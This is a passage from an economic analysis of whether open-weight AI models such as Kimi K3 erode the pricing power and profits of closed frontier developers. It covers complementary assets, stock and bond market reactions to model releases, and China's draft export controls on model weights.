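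Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that open models have already destroyed the leaders' advantage, leaving them with enormous fixed costs and prices that are falling towards the cost of running a model. He expects profits to go to companies with private data, experience deploying AI and customers' trust. He made this argument in March 2026. Anthropic had announced in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and it went on to take in almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Customers were evidently still willing to pay for closed models, so Grogan was at least too early.

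### Where slightly behind is good enough

Gundlach and colleagues predict that followers will eventually catch up almost completely. In their model, once a follower's fixed budget can no longer buy the best model in the world, the follower falls further behind for a little over three years. Then the gap in prediction error starts to shrink. With an older estimate of α, it starts to shrink after about ten years.

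In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same researchers and two colleagues (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) later found that this result depends on what customers value. They call a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the leader and a slower-growing follower eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They proved that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more computing power never lowers the score. A measure without a limit is usually mighty, unless it grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power).

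They give the example of two software engineers. One gives an AI agent tasks of a fixed length and wants it to make fewer mistakes. Its success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as useful to her as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, so he keeps benefiting as models improve.

A small difference in reliability can matter a lot for long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.5%, and a single mistake ruins the task. They succeed 90% and 95% of the time on a 10-step task, 37% and 61% on a 100-step task, and about 1% and 8% on a 500-step task. The better model helps most on tasks of medium length, because both models usually complete short tasks and rarely complete very long ones.

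Tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that frontier models had their largest advantage on tasks of medium difficulty and only a small one on the easiest and hardest tasks. Sellers of closed models therefore have little power to charge more for easy work. This fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that most tokens come from models well below the best. A Mozilla report cited by the Hindustan Times found that people widely see open-weight models as good enough for many tasks, but still behind in reasoning and complex agent work.

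### Hosts, new releases and the open letter

Prices fall only if several hosts can run the model efficiently. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so serving it takes a lot of hardware, and its developer, Moonshot, had to pause new subscriptions because it ran out of capacity. Taboga reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of GLM-5.2. Moonshot set that price before publishing the weights, so it doesn't show what competing hosts would charge. But if only a few companies can run the largest open models, they may not compete very hard.

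Even for smaller models, hosts' costs can differ widely. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on the same type of chip ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending partly on how busy the chip was. A new host with few customers would struggle to match a busy host's costs, so hosting could become concentrated too.

New open models also have to keep arriving. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but an old model falls further behind as the closed ones improve. In the bug-fixing example, suppose open releases stop when the lag is four months, the average Epoch AI measured in early 2026, and the closed model keeps improving at the same pace. The closed model's maximum price would rise from $3 to $5 after four months and to $7 after eight. Competition among hosts may discourage new releases, because a host that undercuts DeepSeek takes revenue that could have paid for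 DeepSeek's next model.

Governments could also restrict releases. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging the US government not to do so prematurely. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text.

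The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers could save frontier models for the problems that need them and use cheaper models for everything else. They could also adapt a model to their own needs without depending on one supplier. The signatories defend distillation as a common and useful technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to copy closed models. The letter does not mention China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from.

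Most of the signatories have an obvious interest in cheaper models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models. Replit, Notion and Cognition build products on models, so cheaper models reduce their costs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies like these. Microsoft and Amazon have more mixed interests because they rent out computing power for open models but also own stakes in closed developers.

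The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain most from restrictions, were missing from the original list of signatories. OpenAI and Google later signed, but Anthropic had not by 3 August. The list suggests that many companies expect to benefit from open models. It is weak evidence that those models restrain frontier prices, because signing requires almost nothing of a company, and a company can want a cheap model for simple work while still paying for Claude.

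### If the value is in the hardest tasks

Open models could handle most of the work while closed sellers still take in most of the money. Suppose that 80 of every 100 bugs are easy enough for both models to fix equally well, and the other 20 are hard enough that the closed seller can charge $7 per attempt. Each attempt costs the closed seller $2 to run, so it would lose money by matching the open model's $1 price and does better to charge $7 and let the customers with easy bugs leave. The open model then handles four fifths of the work, but the closed seller still makes $5 on each attempt at a hard bug.

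Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a similar argument in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*. He says people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best one, because they visibly get more done with it. He would pay $2,000 a month. He also thinks closed developers are better placed to design the model, its tools and the computers that run it to work together. He expects the frontier to remain an oligopoly, much like cloud computing.

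Some usage data fit this view. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found only a weak relationship between a model's price and its use, and concluded that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. But expensive models are often better, so comparing different models can't show how many customers Anthropic would lose if it raised the price of one of its models. Menlo's estimate that open models have 19% of business usage but 4% of spending also fits, though their low prices alone would make their share of spending small.

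Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that coding is only a small part of the economy and that a better model adds little value in most other work. They imagine a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can find many suspicious returns, but officials must justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal. The authority would gain more from reorganising that work than from replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one.

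Goldstein and Salib argue that a closed developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open model can yet do, and that each new open model leaves fewer of those tasks. They think a short period of high profits may even be useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, showed that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a breakthrough. Goldstein and Salib therefore advise governments not to regulate AI companies as monopolies for now.

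This argument holds as long as today's hard tasks stay valuable after open models learn to do them. If customers keep moving on to longer and harder jobs, like the second engineer, the leaders will always have something new to sell at a high price. Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that much of the new spending has gone to harder work, especially coding. Lambert expects the companies around open models to earn more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic, but he expects their margins to be low and the money to be spread among many firms.

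Goldstein and Salib illustrate how little profit strong competition could leave by imagining four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a 1% profit margin. Investors seem to expect much higher margins. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates what OpenAI would need to earn to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In his main case, it would need about $1.3 trillion in revenue in the tenth year and would have to keep 25% of that, or $330 billion, as cash. At a 1% margin, generating the same amount of cash would require $33 trillion in revenue. About three quarters of the value in Peterson's calculation comes from after the tenth year, so even if open models took a decade to reduce OpenAI's margins, they could still undermine most of that valuation.

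## The case that open-weight models move profits instead of ending concentration

If open models make it harder to profit from selling access to a model, customers may keep the savings, or the money could go to whoever controls the other things customers need, such as servers, software, a contract and a way to connect the model to company files. Economists call these complementary assets. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, thinks large US companies own enough of them to stay strong even if someone else gives away an equally good model. He expects open weights to cause heavy losses for some companies, but to move profits around the AI industry rather than eliminate them.

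Suppose a law firm would pay $100 a month for a tool that searches its contracts. The tool needs a model, plus software to find the right documents and keep them confidential. If one company has the only suitable model and another has the only suitable software, they split the $100, perhaps evenly. If several hosts then start selling an equally good open model for $5, the software company can keep up to $95, and the law firm still pays $100. The firm's bill falls only if other companies can supply the software too. A company that owned both the model and the software from the start would lose nothing, because nobody else could offer the complete tool.

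### What a customer buys besides the weights

Taboga describes five protections for the US leaders: bundling, switching costs, differentiation, trust and private information.

Bundling protects them because most customers buy a working service, not just a model. That service includes a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, runs it repeatedly and handles its errors. It also includes tools such as a web browser, servers, and promises about security and support. The service needs search systems because a model's own knowledge stops at the date its training ended. The model can't find today's share price or the latest version of a company's code unless other software fetches it.

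Coding agents offer some evidence for this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but preferred Fable for their daily work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm. They attributed this partly to products like Claude Code. They also suspected that developers train models on problems that closely resemble public tests, which raises scores more than it helps with real work. Only the first explanation supports Taboga's argument. If the second is the main one, K3 was a weaker model than its score suggested.

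Customers also face switching costs, because they would lose their chat history and have to rebuild the connections between an agent and their other software. As evidence, Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. But OpenRouter makes switching easy, so the study is weak evidence of switching costs. Its customers probably paid eight times as much because they valued the extra performance or trusted the closed developers more. Closed models later lost most of their share on OpenRouter, and Taboga accepts that a large enough price difference can overcome switching costs.

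Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long contract to keep them from leaving. The company warned investors about this in its IPO prospectus, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

Differentiation means companies avoid selling identical products. A developer can offer a range of models, some faster or cheaper than the flagship, so a rival that matches the flagship doesn't replace the whole range. K3, for example, produced text at about half the speed of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also differ in whether they handle images or speech, and in how cautious or talkative they are. But open-weight developers can copy much of this variety, and Alibaba already publishes Qwen models in many sizes.

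Trust matters most to customers such as banks, hospitals and government offices, which need a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Downloading a model's weights doesn't give them one, but a company that hosts the model can sign a contract with them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud customers could use K3 through the host Fireworks AI three days after Moonshot published the weights. Customers there still pay a supplier to take responsibility for the model, but they don't have to pay a closed model's developer.

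The last protection is private information, such as Google's index of the web and YouTube, Meta's social networks, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of how customers use and correct their models. Taboga leaves open how long this advantage will last, since rivals may be able to recover much of its value through distillation.

These protections don't all belong to the same companies. Anthropic owns a popular harness but rents its servers, while Microsoft can earn money serving K3, which it didn't train. A closed developer keeps its profits only if it owns the scarce part of the service.

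### The open-source software precedent

Taboga's main historical example is open-source software, which programmers began to share widely in the early 1990s. Companies that sold closed software feared that nobody would pay for a program with a good free substitute. Three decades later, open and closed software are both commercially successful, and he gives four reasons for this.

Open-source software mostly attracted organisations with their own engineers, who wanted to inspect it, change it and run it on any machine. Many other customers wanted a finished product and someone to call when it broke. Closed-software companies also added services that were harder to copy, such as security, database management and consulting. Meanwhile, the market grew enormously. Free web-server software helped make the commercial internet possible, which created demand for databases and cloud computing. Some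 companies learned to profit from their free competitors. Microsoft went from fighting Linux, a free operating system, to supporting it in its cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free alternative to its own database.

AI shows signs of the same pattern. In the 18 months after DeepSeek released R1, weekly use of the four largest US developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold, though their share of total use fell. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also released open-weight models.

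Taboga says open-weight models differ from early open-source software in one important way. Volunteers wrote much of that software, but companies spend large sums to train open-weight models, publish them for strategic reasons, and can change the terms when their strategy changes. Anyone may sell a copy of Linux without paying its developers, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reproduced a stricter condition from K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

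Moonshot has tried to use this clause to collect a share of its hosts' revenue. In August it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge about 43% more than its costs to break even. So competition among hosts wouldn't push the price down to the cost of running the model, as it can when hosts pay no fee. The fee would also help Moonshot pay for its next release.

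Even where the comparison with open-source software holds, a company whose main product becomes free can still lose profits. Taboga stresses that open-source software redistributed profits, and that some of those who had been earning them lost out. Running costs also differ, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to run on a computer its owner already has, while a large AI model needs expensive chips for every answer.

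### When Moonshot ran out of computing power

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and answering queries requires additional memory. Moonshot had trouble serving the model within days of announcing it in mid-July 2026. Requests over 48 hours far exceeded its forecasts and nearly used up its computing capacity, so on 19 July it stopped accepting new subscriptions. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that the pause applied only to consumers. The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand IPO push* reported that Moonshot kept its available capacity for people who had already paid and planned to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added more.

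Taboga treats this as an example of why a strong model isn't a complete product. Moonshot's model was good enough to attract customers willing to pay, but the company didn't have the chips to serve them. US export controls make that shortage harder to fix for Chinese developers than for American ones. Few customers could run K3 themselves instead, because the hardware is so expensive.

However, Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July, when OpenRouter immediately listed seven providers of the model. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, had predicted this in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He argued that a developer with too few chips can publish its weights and let other companies' data centres run the model. It can still sell its own subscriptions and API access.

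This seems to have gone well for Moonshot. It told investors that its annualised revenue had risen from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, and that it expected $2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. But it was still short of capacity, and The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that it was looking for more hardware. By early November, Moonshot had apologised to Kimi users three times in six months, most recently over usage quotas, according to TMTPost's *Kimi 半年三次道歉*.

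Publishing the weights gave Moonshot access to more computers, but it also gave the owners of those computers bargaining power. Reuters described the big cloud companies as the main route to business customers for a developer like Moonshot. Under the terms Moonshot was seeking, the cloud companies would keep at least 70% of the revenue and pay for chips and electricity out of that share. The talks were at an early stage, so the final terms might have been quite different. If the three largest clouds become the usual way to buy open models, customers would still depend on a concentrated cloud market, even with more competition among developers.

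Independent hosts could prevent that. Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. When customers can choose among more companies like Fireworks, a cloud company can charge less for merely having the computers.

### How share prices moved after R1 and K3

Taboga looked for signs of these protections in the stock market. He compared price changes around the release of R1 in January 2025 and the announcement of K3 in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so for them he used futures, contracts that let traders bet on what the shares would be worth after a listing.

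| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World chip shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
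| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses. Taboga thinks investors treated R1 as news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek had already reported a very low training cost for V3, the model underlying R1, and a later account put the cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage at only $294,000. If other companies could match those costs, they would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, so Nvidia and other suppliers lost the most.

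Moonshot made no such claim about K3, and its prices were closer to those of the leading US models. Taboga thinks investors learned that another company could supply a near-frontier model at existing prices. This was worst for developers that sold something similar and had few other sources of revenue. Zhipu (now Z.ai) had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3's release, and MiniMax offered the only open model that accepted both images and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish models, but they have large businesses in shopping, messaging or phones, and none of them lost much.

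The timing supports a link between K3 and the fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices. By midday on launch day, their shares had dropped 21.9% and 13.8%, respectively, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) attributed the selloff to K3's rapid adoption and aggressive pricing. Pricing is a weak explanation for the drop in Zhipu's shares, because K3 cost more than three times as much as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to run through the same set of tests.

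Taboga calls his evidence descriptive because he can't separate the effects of the releases from those of other events on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip shares in general, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news could have made a release's effect look larger or smaller than it was, so he doesn't treat the falls as even an upper limit on that effect.

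He also had to choose which days to count. Investors reacted late to R1, so he started its window four days after the release. That window covers one trading day's change, from Friday's close to Monday's, while the K3 window covers two. The futures on Anthropic and OpenAI traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers or sellers can move the price, so he warns against comparing them directly with ordinary shares.

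Zhipu and MiniMax hadn't listed their shares in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether their prices would have fallen after R1 too. This weakens the contrast between the two episodes, but chip companies' shares clearly fell less after K3.

The American results fit Taboga's explanation badly. Alphabet has its own chips, cloud, search engine and YouTube, so it should have been among the best protected. It fell 6.5%, more than Nvidia and more than three times as much as the Anthropic futures, even though Anthropic has far fewer other businesses. Taboga points out that Alphabet lost much less than Zhipu, but a simpler explanation may be that Zhipu sold the closest substitute for K3. News about the war or chip spending could also explain Alphabet's fall.

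Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Nvidia's sales kept growing after R1, and Zhipu's revenue kept growing after K3. Zhipu's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in July 2026 and reached $1.6 billion in August, according to NDTV Profit.

### What happened to bond yields

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) reduced confounding from other news by studying 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and August 2025. Björkegren, who advises an economic institute at Microsoft, mainly examined yields on US government bonds, the annual return from buying a bond at its current price. Yields tend to rise when people expect faster growth or want to borrow more.

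He estimated how much yields moved compared with their usual trend on each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it. He made separate estimates for open and closed models and adjusted for releases that came close together. Over the whole period, yields on 30-year bonds fell by a total of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to trend around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. If the two kinds of release had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

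Björkegren also compared the releases with randomly chosen dates, left out one or two pairs of releases at a time, and tried shorter and longer periods. The gap between open and closed models generally held up, though it lost statistical significance in some smaller samples. The rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the gap. Chinese and non-Chinese open models had similar effects.

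Björkegren built on *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which found that yields fell around major releases from four US developers. Adding Meta and DeepSeek gave a similar result, which suggests that a few open releases weren't enough to reverse it. Andrews and Farboodi also found larger falls around models that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, but Björkegren found no clear difference of that kind.

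Neither result can settle whether open models move profits, because bond yields depend on the whole economy. Björkegren suggests that open models may encourage more kinds of companies to invest in AI. Big technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves, but smaller ones may have to borrow, which would raise yields. Investors might also expect open models to produce faster growth or greater danger.

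Share prices measure profits more directly, but his results for them were mixed. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When he added 2025, the difference for the S&P 500 disappeared, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Many of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. His sample also ended almost a year before K3 and left out Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, so it can't be used to confirm Taboga's account of that episode.

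### Which US developers depend on selling models

Taboga accepts that a developer that earns most of its money by selling access to its models could lose its profits before it builds up other strengths. Google and Meta are unlikely to be in that position because they earn so much from advertising. xAI has sold few models to businesses, but it is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which can still make a great deal of money from AI by renting out computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

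OpenAI is more exposed if prices collapse. A new developer can't easily match ChatGPT's huge audience, but most of those users pay nothing, and OpenAI has no large business outside AI to support it.

Anthropic fits Taboga's description best. It said in its prospectus that "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools and warned that advanced models might become harder to tell apart, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It has no advertising business or cloud of its own, and it must pay at least $417 billion of its computing commitments however much it sells. More than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Some of that is existing customers moving to each new version, but it also suggests that Anthropic can't rely on an old model for long.

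Claude Code is Anthropic's best defence against open models. Programmers could stay with Anthropic even when an open model catches up with Claude if they mainly value the harness and how it fits into their work, but they could leave for a cheaper tool if they mainly value the model. Anthropic also has time to improve its position because it has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

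If open models did eventually eliminate the profit in selling access, they would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, the two leaders without another large business. Google might then face fewer rivals at the frontier.

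## The case that Chinese open-weight models are not a dependable counterweight

All these effects depend on a steady supply of new open models that customers are free to use, and sceptics doubt that the supply is secure. Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models once they can sell them, and the Chinese or American government may block the models. A business that leaves OpenAI or Anthropic for a Chinese model may also still be dependent, but in a different way.

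### Why a company gives its weights away

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from an Indian policy institute, cites an estimate that training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million in 2026. A company that spends that much and then lets anyone download the model must expect to benefit in some way other than by selling it.

Publishing weights mainly helps startups reach more users. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Programmers abroad then found that Kimi was cheap and good at coding. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing weights doesn't improve the base model but helps the company find customers. He gave the example of a startup that trains its own legal agent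 on top of Kimi K2.

Releasing models openly also helps companies hire and raise money. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese startups how much attention an open release could attract from investors and potential staff. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called open source more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one, and said that contributing to it earns his company respect.

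Foreign customers may also trust a model more if they can run it themselves. Many companies won't send confidential data to a server that a Chinese company controls, but they may accept the same model on their own machines or from a host in their own country. Airbnb said that the few Chinese models it used ran only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

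Alibaba has a further motive to release free models because it rents out computing power. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects them to increase demand for Alibaba's cloud, where revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of that growth to developers who build on Qwen, though the AI boom was also raising cloud revenue at companies with closed models.

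A free model can also hurt competitors by reducing their revenue, which leaves them less to spend on their next models.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject the explanation that Chinese developers publish their models mainly because they are short of chips. They point out that Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese developer and has also published the most models, while several startups with fewer chips tried to keep theirs closed. But Moonshot clearly ran short of capacity, and Alibaba closed its best model for a while in 2026, which fits the explanation because Alibaba has plenty of servers.

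### When developers stop publishing

Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind. In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Yang said that if he had a leading model, it would "very likely be irrational" to publish it, and that laggards were the ones who might. This weakens the case for relying on open models to hold down prices, because an open model limits the leaders' prices most when it is close to the frontier, which is also when its developer could earn the most by keeping it closed.

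Meta published Llama's weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced a new model, Muse Spark, through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights, according to the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Meta could have afforded to keep publishing weights, since it earns so much from advertising and can buy the best chips freely. Its change suggests that a company can abandon openness without being short of money.

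Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing the weights of its best models. Earlier in 2026, it sold access to the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API. With Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing the weights of its top "Max" models, but like Moonshot it wants a share of outside hosts' revenue. Webster thinks Alibaba probably closed the earlier model for business reasons, because it has the servers to handle users and other cloud services to sell them. Its quick return to open weights may mean that a closed Qwen was hard to sell while other Chinese developers were still giving their models away. If so, one developer closing its models matters much less than several doing so at once.

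Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Moonshot sold K3 through its own API for 11 days before it released the weights, a delay that made little difference. Kotasthane and colleagues think delays of six months are plausible in future. In the earlier bug-fixing example, a six-month delay would increase the open model's lag from four months to ten, and raise the highest price a closed seller could charge from $3 to $6. Customers could still use the Chinese model's API during the delay, but they would have to buy from a single seller and send it their data.

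Licences have become stricter too. DeepSeek released R1 on terms that let anyone copy and reuse it. Moonshot called K2's licence "modified MIT", after one of the most permissive software licences, but dropped that name for K3, as Willison noticed. Under K3's licence, large hosts now need a separate agreement, and products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K3". Companies that only use the model internally still pay nothing, and Moonshot can't impose the new terms on people who already have K2.

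### How much should a developer share?

Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this decision. It describes any established developer that expects a new competitor, not Chinese developers in particular. In the model, openness is a matter of degree and includes documentation and tools as well as weights.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, the developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to share. A customer, such as the company behind the Cursor coding tool, then decides how much work to put into adapting the AI model for its own users. The more the developer shares, the cheaper this work is. As people use the product, the customer learns how the AI model behaves, which makes later models from the same family cheaper to adapt.

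In the second period, a competitor offers another model, and the customer either stays or switches. The customer's experience with the first model gives it a reason to stay. But some of what the first developer shared, such as tools for testing a model or preparing data, also works with the competitor's model, so openness makes it easier to leave.

Suppose the customer would save $3 million by staying, because of its experience with the model, and $6 million by switching if the developer shared everything it could. If the two models are otherwise equally attractive, a fully open developer loses the customer. The developer could keep the customer by sharing less, so that switching saves under $3 million. Or it could charge a lower fee in the first period, so that the customer uses the model more and gains experience worth, say, $5 million. The developer could then share more and still keep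 the customer.

Xu and colleagues found that the most profitable strategy depends on how quickly the customer gains experience that helps only with the developer's own models.

| Strategy | Value of experience | First-period fee | Openness | What the customer does later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Low | High | Full | Switches |
| Defend | Medium | High | Restricted, but less so as experience becomes more valuable | Stays |
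| Dominate | High | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

With Harvest, the developer shares everything because keeping the customer would cost too much, and it earns what it can before the customer leaves. With Dominate, it gives up some revenue at first and recovers it in the second period.

Forced openness can therefore backfire. Suppose a government makes a developer that uses Dominate share everything. Switching now saves the customer $6 million, which is more than the $5 million its experience with the developer's model is worth, so it will leave. With no future revenue from that customer to justify a low fee, the developer switches to Harvest and charges more. The higher fee can discourage the customer from adapting the model, even though the work has become easier, and users then get a worse product. The customer benefits later, when it can adapt the competitor's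 model more cheaply. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the early loss is greater than the later gain. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the competitor's model.

Chinese open-weight developers fit this model only loosely. In the model, a developer can share everything and still charge a high fee, but in practice hosts can undercut a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence. K3's stricter licence brings Moonshot closer to the model's assumptions. Moonshot and its peers are also mostly newcomers outside China, trying to win customers from established American companies.

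The model does suggest that a developer's openness will change as its customers become more attached to it. Kotasthane and colleagues expect something similar from Alibaba. More than 200,000 models have been built from its Qwen models, but they think most customers could still leave fairly easily, so Alibaba would lose them to other open models if it closed its own now. Once customers' software depended heavily on Alibaba's cloud, the company could close its models and charge for access.

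### China's draft export controls

A developer that wants to publish may soon need permission. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

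- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

The Chinese models with the most training so far used about a fifth of the first limit. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceed the second. Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai are smaller, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the second limit too. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third condition is the vaguest, because the ministries didn't name a ranking and a model could qualify on a single narrow measure.

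The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect K3's published weights. Its effect on new models is less clear, because a model isn't public until its developer releases it. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let a company go ahead once it had registered. Even then, registration could give officials advance notice of each major release and a chance to object.

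The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. However, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example, and warns companies not to rely on the promised automatic licences yet. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The scope of the registration duty was unsettled in late November, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

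*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reported that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. Deploying a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence. If the final rules keep this distinction, developers will find it easier to sell access themselves than to supply an independent foreign host. That would weaken the competition among hosts that keeps open models cheap.

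Webster, writing two months before the draft, thought Beijing was unlikely to stop open releases soon. The government had the power to stop them but had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had praised openness in July, though he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster doubted that officials worried much about dissidents using open models, because the state already watches online communication closely. He thought a major cyberattack, or proof that a model could help someone develop a pathogen, would be more likely to change their minds. Officials may also expect American developers to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react, though less if Chinese models caught up.

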